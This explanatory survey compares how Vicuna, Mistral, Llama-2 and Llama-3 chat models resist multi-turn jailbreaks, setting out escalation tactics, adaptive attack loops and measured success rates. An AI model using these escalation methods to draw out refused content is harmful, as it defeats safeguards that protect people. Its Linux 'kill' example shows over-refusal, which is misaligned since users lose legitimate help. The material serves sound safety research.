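# Why Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models differ in their susceptibility to multi-turn jailbreaks

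## The four model families and how a multi-turn attack proceeds

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to lead a language model, over several messages, to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. Researchers usually try these attacks on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families are frequent targets.

The four model families differ greatly in how easily multi-turn attacks succeed against them. In *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested one multi-turn method on several models. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 90% of the test requests, and Llama-2 to 52%. There are several possible explanations for such differences. Developers put very different amounts of effort into training their models to refuse. Models that follow a conversation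 well may also be easier to lead into harmful answers. Refusal may work differently inside each model, or the reported differences may come more from the tests than from the models.

### The models and their versions

Each family is a series of releases, and an attack always runs against one exact released version, called a checkpoint. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, and "chat" and "Instruct" both mark a version that its maker trained to hold a conversation.

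| Checkpoint | Maker | Release | Sizes | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.3 | LMSYS | 22 June 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B | Llama 1 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | LMSYS | 1 August 2023 | 7B, 13B | Llama 2 |
| Llama-2-chat | Meta | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Llama 3 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | Meta | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 |
| Llama-3.3 Instruct | Meta | 6 December 2024 | 70B | Llama 3.1 |
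| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | Mistral AI | 27 September 2023 | 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Mistral AI | 11 December 2023 | 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | Mistral AI | 22 May 2024 | 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 46.7B | Mixtral 8x7B |

LMSYS, a group of students and academics from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, made Vicuna by further training Meta's original LLaMA model. According to LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the group used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight graphics processors, and the 13B model cost about $300 to train. Version 1.3 is still based on the original LLaMA. Version 1.5 is based on Llama 2 and, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, was trained on around 125,000 conversations.

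*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes both Meta's base model and Llama-2-chat, the conversational version that attack papers test. Meta also trained a 34B model but delayed its release because the team had not had time to red-team it (to probe it for harmful behaviour). Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat start from the same base model, so if one refuses a request and the other complies under identical test conditions, the difference must come from what LMSYS and Meta did afterwards. This reasoning doesn't apply to Vicuna v1.3, which starts from a different model. Papers therefore need to specify the Vicuna version, but Cheng and colleagues' list of models gives only "Vicuna-7b".

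The name "Llama 3" is also ambiguous. Meta released the first Llama-3 models in April 2024 and Llama-3.1 in July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) presents only Llama-3.1 results but calls the models "Llama 3" for short. Llama-3.3 exists only at 70B. Its model card, which PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* reproduces, names Llama-3.1-70B as the base, so Llama-3.3 is also a retrained version of an earlier release.

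The French company Mistral AI released its 7B model in September 2023 under a licence that permits almost any use. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) presents the first Instruct version as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" that the base model takes well to further training. Two updates followed, according to the version list in Mistral AI's *Model weights*. The first, v0.2, changed how far back the model can look in a text. The second, v0.3, was a smaller technical change that added a larger vocabulary and the ability to call external software functions.

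Mixtral is a larger relative of Mistral AI's 7B model. Each layer has eight parallel blocks, and a small routing network picks two of them for each token (a word or part of one), according to *Revolutionizing Undergraduate Learning* (2024), a paper on a teaching tool called CourseGPT. Mixtral uses only about 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters on each token, which makes it fast for its size, but all of them must be held in memory.

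### How a chat model is made

Every model in the table began with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well. Llama 2's pretraining used about 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's used about 15 trillion. The resulting base model encodes a lot of information and can continue any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

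Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For Llama-2-chat, Meta gathered 27,540 examples from paid annotators. For Vicuna, LMSYS used ChatGPT's replies instead. In both cases the training penalised errors only in the assistant's replies, so the model learned to answer users rather than imitate them.

Some developers then add preference training. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons for Llama-2-chat, and the dialogues in them ran to 3.9 turns on average, so multi-turn conversation was part of the material from the start. The comparisons go into a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Touvron and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

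loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt with the conversation before it, y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the rejected answer, and r is the score. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Meta built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, which made it hard for a single model to score both well.

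The developer can use these scores to improve the chat model. In rejection sampling, the chat model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. For Llama-2, Meta ran this step only on the 70B model and trained the smaller models on its answers, so part of Llama-2-7b-chat's behaviour comes from the larger model. Meta finished with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers. For Llama-3.1, it kept rejection sampling but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

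Safety training is the part of these stages that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta invested heavily in it, while LMSYS conceded that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety and Mistral AI describes its open models as "not tuned for safety". Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama-2-13b-chat how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. The model declined on ethical grounds when given Meta's system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation to set how the model should behave, but answered correctly without it.

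### What the model takes in before each answer

A chat model has no memory of a conversation apart from the transcript. Each time the user sends a message, the software combines the conversation so far into one text, with labels that mark who wrote what, and passes it to the model. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it.

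Cheng and colleagues write this down compactly. With q for the user's messages and a for the model's answers, the context before the third answer is

c₃ = (q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂)

and the third answer is a₃ = g(q₃ | c₃), where g stands for the model. Half of the items in c₃ are the model's own earlier output. Whatever it wrote in the first two turns now shapes the third in the same way as the user's words do, and perhaps more strongly: in preliminary experiments, Cheng and colleagues had the impression that models treat text of their own making as safer than text from the user. That is a hint from early trials and they attach no figure to it.

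How much of the transcript a model can hold depends on the checkpoint. The first Vicuna held 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, which a handful of long answers will fill. Llama-2-chat holds twice as many. Llama-3 holds 8,000 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, and Llama-3.1 holds 128,000. Mistral v0.1 holds 8,000 tokens, according to its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), and the two later versions hold 32,000.

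Version 0.1 also uses a sliding window, so at each of its 32 layers a token can draw directly only on the 4,096 tokens before it. Older text still has an indirect influence, because information moves forward by one window per layer. Mistral AI dropped the window in v0.2, so "Mistral-7B" could handle the opening turns of a long attack rather differently depending on the version.

### The shape of a multi-turn attack

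As a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject, suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how a particular card trick works, and the model refuses when asked directly. A multi-turn attack begins with a harmless question on the general subject, perhaps about the history of stage magic. Each follow-up picks up something in the model's own answer, such as a performer it mentioned, and moves a little closer to the trick. The attacker asks how the trick works last, when the request reads as the next step in a conversation where the model has already discussed everything around it.

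In Cheng and colleagues' version, each question before the last is as innocuous as possible on its own, because a refusal along the way makes the attack fail. They found that preliminary questions unrelated to the final request did not work. Putting all the questions into one message without the model's answers also failed in early trials, but pasting the questions and answers together into one message worked well. The model's replies therefore seem to be necessary, but it may matter less whether they entered the context through a real exchange.

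Attacks differ in whether they respond to the target model, the model whose refusals they are trying to overcome. A fixed-script attack uses questions written before the conversation starts and keeps them the same whatever the target replies. In Cheng and colleagues' fixed-script attack, a second language model, the attacker model, writes the questions from three hand-made examples. Cheng and colleagues found that questions written for one target often succeeded on others. An adaptive attack chooses each message based on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the attacker model can rephrase the request, return to less sensitive questions or try another approach.

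Comparisons between models depend on whether the attack is scripted or adaptive. With a fixed script, every target gets the same questions, though the transcripts still differ because each model answers differently. In an adaptive attack, the questions themselves vary between targets, and success depends on the attacker model's skill as well as the target's weakness.

### How researchers count a success

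The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Whoever or whatever decides this is the judge, which may be a person, a list of rules or another language model. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, treat the judge as a function g that returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 for a harmless refusal. For N requests with final answers y₁ to y_N, the measured rate is then

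ASR = ( g(y₁) + g(y₂) + … + g(y_N) ) / N

The two values of g leave out a common case, in which a model accepts the request but produces something too vague or wrong to harm anyone. Such an answer is neither a refusal nor much of a success, and different judges will classify it differently.

Cheng and colleagues used 50 requests, so each one changes the result by two percentage points, and their 52% for Llama-2 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The gap to Vicuna's 90% is too wide for chance to explain, but chance could easily produce a gap of five or ten points in a test of this size.

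Then there is the attempt budget: the number of turns, retries and separate conversations that an attack may use on each request. Chat models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time, and many researchers count a request as a success if any attempt works. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

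1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests fail every time, so actual success rates climb more slowly. But a model that looks fairly robust after one attempt can look very vulnerable after ten, and two papers that allow different numbers of attempts can report very different success rates for the same checkpoint.

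### Why these models became the usual targets

Cost is the obvious reason. According to Mistral AI, Mistral-7B runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Mixtral-8x7B needs 100 gigabytes. An experiment with hundreds of requests and many turns each would be expensive on a commercial service, but on a 7B model it costs little more than the electricity.

The other major advantage of these models for researchers is that a downloaded checkpoint does not change. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Mistral AI gives 30 March 2025 as the retirement date for all three versions of its 7B model, but its pages still link to the weights, so anyone can repeat a 2023 experiment on the same parameters. Researchers can also record what happens inside the model during a refusal and alter the model, neither of which a commercial chat service permits. Once a few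 papers had used Vicuna and Llama-2, later researchers had good reason to include them, if only to compare results.

Researchers still use these models, although they are now dated. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, reported 77,794 downloads of Vicuna-7b-v1.5 in a month, though the count does not show who downloaded the model or why. In a 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues still tested their method on four open-weight models.

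By October 2026, even Llama-3.3 is nearly two years old. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-8B* ranks Llama 3-8B 211th of the 248 models on its capabilities index, and most of the Vicuna and Llama-2 checkpoints are older still. Attack success rates on these models cannot be used as estimates for the newest systems, which are far more capable and were trained differently. Commercial products may also surround the model with separate filters, which an attack on the bare weights does not face. Meta, for example, released Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama-3.1 to screen a model's inputs and outputs.

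## Measured success rates on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3

Papers use different requests, judges and attempt budgets, so results from the few research groups that have tested several of the four families side by side are the best guide to how much the models differ.

### One set of questions for every model

Cheng and colleagues come closest to covering all four families. Their attacker model, WizardLM-70B, wrote a fixed script for each of 50 harmful requests, with two questions before the request itself. Every target model got the same scripts. The requests come from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, and another team had hand-picked these 50 to avoid near-duplicates.

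Each request was tried once on each model. The software always chose the most probable next token for the open-weight models, so a repeat run should have produced the same answers. The commercial models ran on their providers' default settings, and their results could change on a repeat run. People read the answers and counted a success if the answer effectively dealt with the original request.

According to human judges, Mixtral-8x7B gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests, Vicuna to 90%, Llama-3-8B to 60% and Llama-2-7B to 52%. The rate was 86% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 12% for Claude 2. Llama-2, a small open-weight model, therefore gave harmful answers much less often than GPT-4, but far more often than Claude 2. It also had the lowest rate of the four open-weight models under both automatic judges that Cheng and colleagues tried.

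The models were tested with different system prompts, however. Both Llama models had Meta's default Llama-2 prompt, while Vicuna's prompt only describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Meta's prompt alone can make Llama-2 refuse, as it did with the harmless question about Linux, so some of the 38-point gap between Llama-2 and Vicuna may come from the prompt. The size of the Vicuna model is also unclear, because Cheng and colleagues give it as 7B in their list of models but as 13B in their settings and their tests of defences. The Mistral AI model in the comparison is the much larger Mixtral, so the test has no figure for Mistral-7B.

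WizardLM sometimes refused to write a script, and Cheng and colleagues counted those cases as failed attacks. They think this lowered Vicuna's score, but it can explain at most two of the five failed attacks on Vicuna. All the targets shared the same scripts, and the attack succeeded against Mixtral on 48 of the 50 requests, so at most two scripts can have been missing.

The paper also reports success rates for four single-turn attacks on the same requests. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting one prompt in response to the target's refusals, and TAP does this along several branches at once. GCG uses the target's weights to compute a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. ICA puts examples of harmful answers in front of the request. PAIR succeeded on 94% of requests with Vicuna and 10% with Llama-2. The corresponding rates were 98% and 4% for TAP, 98% and 50% for GCG,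 and 14% and 0% for ICA.

Llama-2 resisted all five attacks better than Vicuna did, but the gap ranged from 14 to 94 points. Attack success rates on Mixtral stayed within six points of those on Vicuna. The multi-turn attack succeeded slightly less often than PAIR on Vicuna, but about five times as often on Llama-2. Llama-2 would have seemed nearly safe if tested only with PAIR and TAP, but the multi-turn attack got past it about half the time with three ordinary-looking messages.

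Cheng and colleagues sent Llama-2 the prompts that PAIR, TAP and GCG had used successfully against Vicuna, and none worked. The multi-turn scripts, which WizardLM had written without reference to any target, still worked on 52% of the requests. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scripts' reliance on meaning, which every target can follow, rather than on the quirks of one model.

### What 50 requests can settle

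The eight points between Llama-3 and Llama-2 amount to four requests out of 50. Could that be chance? Because the software picked both models' tokens without any randomness, the chance lies in the choice of requests: another 50 would have given somewhat different totals. The usual way to check is to divide the gap by the amount that two such rates typically vary. For rates p₁ and p₂, each from n requests,

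z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap. Researchers conventionally treat a z above about 1.96 as evidence of a real difference, because two equally vulnerable models would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in 20.

Llama-2 gave in on 26 requests and Llama-3 on 30, which makes the rates 0.52 and 0.60:

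z = 0.08 / √( 0.52 × 0.48/50 + 0.60 × 0.40/50 ) = 0.08 / 0.099 ≈ 0.8

Two equally vulnerable models would show a gap this large about four times in ten. If the rates stayed at 52% and 60%, the test would need roughly 300 requests per model to reach 1.96. Vicuna complied with 45 requests, and the same calculation for Llama-2 and Vicuna gives 0.38 / 0.082, or about 4.6. A common variant that pools both models' results to estimate the standard error gives 4.2. With either method, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tests.

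This calculation treats the models as if each had faced its own 50 requests. In fact they faced the same ones, and some requests are easier to refuse than others whatever the model. A paired test removes that shared variation by looking only at the requests on which two models behaved differently. Let b be the number of requests on which only the second model gave in, and c the number on which only the first did. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses

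z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

An exact answer requires the result for each request, but the totals narrow the range. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, b − c must be 4. If Llama-3 complied with every request that Llama-2 did, plus four more, z would be 4/√4, or 2. If the two models overlapped as little as the totals allow, b would be 24, c would be 20, and z would be 0.6. Even a z of 2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is unreliable when so few requests count. Four differences would all point the same way by chance one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side.

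However these 50 results overlap, they cannot establish that Llama-3 is more vulnerable than Llama-2. Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for Llama-3's higher score, but their test does not show that the difference is more than chance. The results do show a difference between Vicuna and Llama-2, where b − c is 19 and z lies between 3.5 and 4.4 for any possible overlap.

### When the attack reacts to the target

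In *Chain of Attack*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran a fixed-script attack and an adaptive attack on the same models, including Llama-2-7b-chat and a longer-context version of Vicuna-13B-v1.5. They also used that Vicuna checkpoint as the attacker model.

The attacker model first drafts three candidate series of questions, each moving towards the harmful request over at most five turns. The fixed-script version sends the questions to the target as drafted. In the version with feedback, a separate program measures how close in meaning each reply is to the harmful request. If the latest reply is closer than the one before, the attack goes on to the next turn. If not, the attacker model rewrites the question or goes back to an earlier turn. The process stops when the judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, classifies an answer as unsafe and as doing what the request asked, or after 20 rounds.

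Yang and colleagues used two sets of 50 AdvBench requests. The first is the selection Cheng and colleagues also used, and the second is the 50 requests that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most toxic. On the first set, feedback raised the success rate from 42% to 96% on Vicuna and from 4% to 28% on Llama-2. On the second, it raised the rate from 32% to 60% on Vicuna and from 4% to 32% on Llama-2. Even the statistically weakest of the four gaps between the two models, 60% against 32%, has a z-score of about 2.9.

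Vicuna refuses harmful requests when they are made directly. Yang and colleagues sent the bare requests to each model as a baseline, and Vicuna complied with one of the 50 in the first set and none in the second. Llama-2 complied with none in either set. The two models therefore behave almost identically until someone attacks them, but Vicuna stops refusing sooner when an attacker approaches the subject indirectly.

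On the first set, feedback raised the success rate by 54 percentage points on Vicuna and 24 on Llama-2, but Llama-2's rate rose sevenfold while Vicuna's slightly more than doubled. On the second set, both rates rose by 28 points. The change matters more in practice for Llama-2, because a fixed script alone would have suggested that it was close to immune. The version with feedback also gets more attempts at each request, so these figures don't separate the effect of reacting to the replies from the effect of trying more times.

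Vicuna both wrote the questions and was a target, and its questions might work unusually well on itself, which would make it look weaker than it is. Results for the other targets suggest that this mattered little. With the same attacker, attack success rates on the first set were 94% for ChatGLM2-6B and 90% for Baichuan2-7B, two Chinese open-weight models. On the second set the rates were 92% and 86%, far higher than Vicuna's. Llama-2 is the exception among these models, and Vicuna is fairly typical of small models of its time.

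Yang and colleagues also took conversations that had succeeded on one model and replayed them on the others. Of those that had worked on Vicuna, none from the first set and 4% from the second worked on Llama-2, compared with 27% and 41% on Baichuan2. Of those that had worked on GPT-3.5, 35% from the first set worked on Vicuna and 6% on Llama-2, but for the second set the rate was 10% on both models (three conversations out of 29).

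Two papers found a similar gap between Vicuna and Llama-2 but very different success rates. Each paper tested a fixed script on the same 50 requests. Cheng and colleagues measured 90% on Vicuna and 52% on Llama-2-7B, while Yang and colleagues measured 42% and 4%. The gap is 38 points in both papers, though the exact match is a coincidence, and the two rates for Llama-2-7B differ by 48 points. The papers used different attacker models, judges and limits on answer length (1,024 tokens in one and 300 in the other). Comparing Yang and colleagues' 42% for Vicuna with Cheng and colleagues' 52% for Llama-2 would make Llama-2 look more vulnerable, although both papers found the opposite.

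### Stronger attackers and scores near 100%

If an attack succeeds on nearly every request, its success rates will be similar across models even if some are more susceptible than others. This happened in *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose attack is named after the psychological finding that people who have agreed to a small favour are readier to agree to a large one. The attacker model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a series of 12 questions that runs from harmless to fully harmful. When the target refuses a question, the attacker model either asks it to revise its previous answer to fit the question better, or adds an intermediate question between the last question it accepted and the one it refused.

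Weng and colleagues drew 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 80 from HarmBench, two standard test collections, and used GPT-4o as the judge. They allowed three attempts, and an attack took 16 messages per request on average. They tested seven models, including Mistral-7B-v0.2, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not Vicuna or Llama-2.

On JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests with Llama-3, 96% with Mistral and 92% with Llama-3.1. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 93% with Llama-3 and 94% with both Mistral and Llama-3.1. Llama-3 had the highest success rate of the three on JailbreakBench but the lowest on HarmBench, and none of these gaps is large enough to rank the models.

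Weaker attacks on the same requests do show differences between the models. ActorAttack, a multi-turn method that approaches the subject through related people and things, succeeded on 70% of the JailbreakBench requests with Mistral, 63% with Llama-3.1 and 59% with Llama-3. On HarmBench, the rates were 69%, 53% and 50%. Another multi-turn attack, which Weng and colleagues abbreviate as CoA and credit to a different team from Yang's, had lower success rates but ranked the models in the same order on both benchmarks. The attacks succeeded more often on Mistral than on Llama-3 in all four comparisons, and the difference passes the 1.96 significance threshold in two. This is decent evidence that Mistral-7B-v0.2 is easier to attack than Llama-3-8B. The evidence for a difference between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 is weaker.

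Weng and colleagues then weakened their attack by removing the two components that get the target to revise its answers and the one that inserts intermediate questions. On JailbreakBench, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama-3 and from 92% to 75% on Llama-3.1. Llama-3 had looked slightly weaker than its successor under the full attack, but it looked clearly stronger under the weakened one (z of about 2.4). When they restored only the intermediate questions, success rose to 91% on Llama-3.1 but only 63% on Llama-3. The answer-revision components therefore mattered mainly on Llama-3, and the full attack's success rates don't show how much more that model took to jailbreak.

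Attacks on Llama-3 reached their highest success rate with nine steps on the ladder, while attacks on Llama-3.1 needed 12. Llama-3 may therefore be harder to jailbreak without the special components but need a shorter conversation when they are present.

Multi-turn jailbreaks worked on Mistral with little tailoring. Weng and colleagues recorded conversations that had jailbroken Llama-3.1 and replayed them to Mistral, which gave harmful answers to 76% of the requests. For conversations recorded on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 85%, compared with 96% when the full attack adapted to Mistral directly.

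Retries alone can narrow the gap between models' measured success rates. If a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time on one model and 80% on another, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 94% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about five. A test of 100 requests will often miss a gap that small.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, achieved even higher success rates. They trained fairly small attacker models by reinforcement learning, scoring each message in a conversation separately, partly for its immediate effect and partly for what it made possible later. Earlier training methods had often given every message in a conversation the same score, so a useful opening question received as much credit as a wasted one. The two versions of the attack averaged success rates of 98.26% and 97.88% across four target models and three collections of requests.

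An average of 98.26% leaves almost no room for the four models to differ. If it is a plain mean and three of the models were at 100%, the fourth would still be at 93%. The best earlier method in the same comparison averaged 86.58%, so by the same calculation one model could be as low as 46%. Attacks this strong can show whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds, but they are nearly useless for ranking models.

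The effort an attack takes would be a more informative measure at that level. Yang and colleagues counted how often their successful attacks called the attacker model, and Llama-2 took more calls than the other targets. Attack success rate counts a jailbreak after two messages the same as one after 30, but the longer attack is more work and gives a provider more chances to notice. Weng and colleagues did not test Llama-2, so it is unknown whether its lead would hold against an attack as strong as theirs. Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack failed on more than two thirds of the requests to Llama-2.

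### An attack fitted to each model

An attacker with access to a model's weights can do more than adapt to its replies. They can compute which changes to a prompt would make that model less likely to refuse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for many open-weight models in *JailBound* and measured the success rate before and after adapting the prompts. Their attack is single-turn, and they leave multi-turn attacks to future work, so their figures can't be used to rank models by multi-turn vulnerability. The figures do show how a ranking can change when the attacker adapts to each model separately.

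Wu and colleagues started with 169 prompts, each for a different combination of type of harm, setting and attack technique. Before optimisation, these prompts succeeded in 39.6% of cases with Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 24.1% with Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 21.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, according to the judge model Octopus-SEval-14B. They then used the target model's weights to adjust part of each prompt, making the opening words of a compliant answer more probable and those of a refusal less probable. They converted the result back into text and sent it to the same model.

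Optimisation raised the success rate to 54.0% on Vicuna, 50.1% on Mistral and 61.2% on Llama-3.1, which had previously been the most resistant of the three. Before optimisation, the 18-point gap between Vicuna and Llama-3.1 was too large for chance (z is about 3.7), but the seven-point gap in the other direction afterwards was not (z is about 1.3). The safe conclusion is only that optimisation removed Llama-3.1's advantage. A second version of the optimisation, which looks for prompts on the border between refusal and compliance, produced the same order, with success rates of 46.8% on Llama-3.1, 39.6% on Vicuna and 34.9% on Mistral.

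This suggests that Llama-3.1 resists generic prompts but not attacks optimised against it. Llama-2 may resist such attacks better. GCG, which also uses the target's own weights, had a success rate of 50% against Llama-2 and 98% against Vicuna in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. Wu and colleagues' Meta models all come from the 3.1 and 3.2 releases, so no single test compares Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 under the same optimisation.

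*JailBound* tests more models, which also helps with two uncertainties in Cheng and colleagues' results. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Vicuna-13B-v1.5 differ by less than two points before optimisation and by about four afterwards, so it probably matters little which of them Cheng and colleagues tested. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 22.2% to 56.4%, close to Mistral-7B-v0.3 before and after optimisation, so it is a tolerable stand-in for the smaller model, though the two might still differ under a multi-turn attack.

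Vicuna and Mistral models are hard to rank by susceptibility. In Cheng and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded on only three more of the 50 requests against Mixtral than against Vicuna. Wu and colleagues' unoptimised prompts succeeded much more often against Vicuna than against Mistral-7B, but those prompts were single messages, and the gap shrank to four percentage points after optimisation.

### The results side by side

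The studies use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Where a study used two sets of requests, a slash separates the two results.

| Model | Attack | Judge | Requests | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Fixed script, Cheng and colleagues | People | 50 | 96% |
| Vicuna (7B or 13B) | Fixed script, Cheng and colleagues | People | 50 | 90% |
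| Llama-3-8B | Fixed script, Cheng and colleagues | People | 50 | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed script, Cheng and colleagues | People | 50 | 52% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | Fixed script, Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 / 50 | 42% / 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed script, Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 / 50 | 4% / 4% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | Adaptive, Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 / 50 | 96% / 60% |
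| Llama-2-7B | Adaptive, Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 / 50 | 28% / 32% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | ActorAttack, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 70% / 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ActorAttack, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 63% / 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 59% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Foot-In-The-Door, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 96% / 94% |
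| Llama-3.1-8B | Foot-In-The-Door, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 92% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Foot-In-The-Door, Weng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 / 80 | 98% / 93% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Single-turn, before and after optimisation, Wu and colleagues | Octopus-SEval-14B | 169 | 39.6%, then 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Single-turn, before and after optimisation, Wu and colleagues | Octopus-SEval-14B | 169 | 24.1%, then 50.1% |
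| Llama-3.1-8B | Single-turn, before and after optimisation, Wu and colleagues | Octopus-SEval-14B | 169 | 21.4%, then 61.2% |

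## The view that safety training explains the differences

One natural explanation is that some makers trained their models much more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. Meta spent months on this training for Llama-2-chat. LMSYS trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, so the model learned only from the refusals those answers happened to contain. Mistral AI published its 7B model as a demonstration, with no documented safety training. Measured attack success rates follow roughly the same order, with the highest rates on Mistral and Vicuna models and the lowest on Llama-2.

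The best evidence for this view comes from comparing Vicuna v1.5 with Llama-2-chat, because both are built on the Llama 2 base model, which does little to avoid harmful output. Meta chose not to filter toxic text aggressively from the pretraining data, and Touvron and colleagues advised developers to deploy the base model only after significant safety tuning. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes hateful text about particular groups, the 7B base model produced toxic text 21.25% of the time and Llama-2-7b-chat 0.00%. Context length doesn't explain the gap between the two chat models either. LMSYS released Vicuna v1.5 with the same 4,000-token limit as Llama-2-chat, and also in a 16,000-token version.

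### What Meta did for Llama-2-chat

Meta's annotators began by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Each prompt combined a type of harm with a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. They also wrote safe answers, and Meta trained the model to reproduce them. Meta stopped collecting these examples after a few thousand and moved on to preference training, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

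Here annotators picked the safer of two answers to a risky prompt, and their choices trained the safety reward model. During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the safety score r_s with the helpfulness score r_h by a simple rule:

r = r_s, if the prompt carries a safety tag or r_s < 0.15

r = r_h, otherwise

An answer that scores below the safety threshold of 0.15 therefore earns no reward for helpfulness. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If a harmless-looking multi-turn conversation had no safety tag, only the threshold could stop an unsafe answer from being rewarded for helpfulness.

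Touvron and colleagues also tested how the amount of safety data affects the model. They trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe answers disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The model also refused more harmless requests. This is good evidence that safety data makes a model's answers safer, though Meta's own reward models did the scoring and the scores don't measure resistance to a deliberate multi-turn attack.

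Another technique, context distillation, moves the effect of a safety prompt into the model's weights. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky request and recorded the model's answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Sometimes the instruction made a good answer vague and preachy, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Llama-2-chat should therefore keep some of its caution when a researcher leaves out the system prompt.

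More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Their methods included extended dialogues, so Meta looked for multi-turn weaknesses before release. After each exercise, Meta used the results to train the model further, then tested it again. On the 7B model, the number of prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

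Early versions of Llama-2-chat tended to forget an opening instruction after a few turns. Meta addressed this with Ghost Attention, a way of preparing training conversations. Meta took a dialogue, added an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" to every user message, and had the latest version of the model answer with the instruction in view. It then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and trained the model to give the same answer. The earlier assistant messages might not fit the instruction, so Meta trained the model only on the final answer. With this training, the model followed an opening instruction for more than 20 turns, up to the limit of its context.

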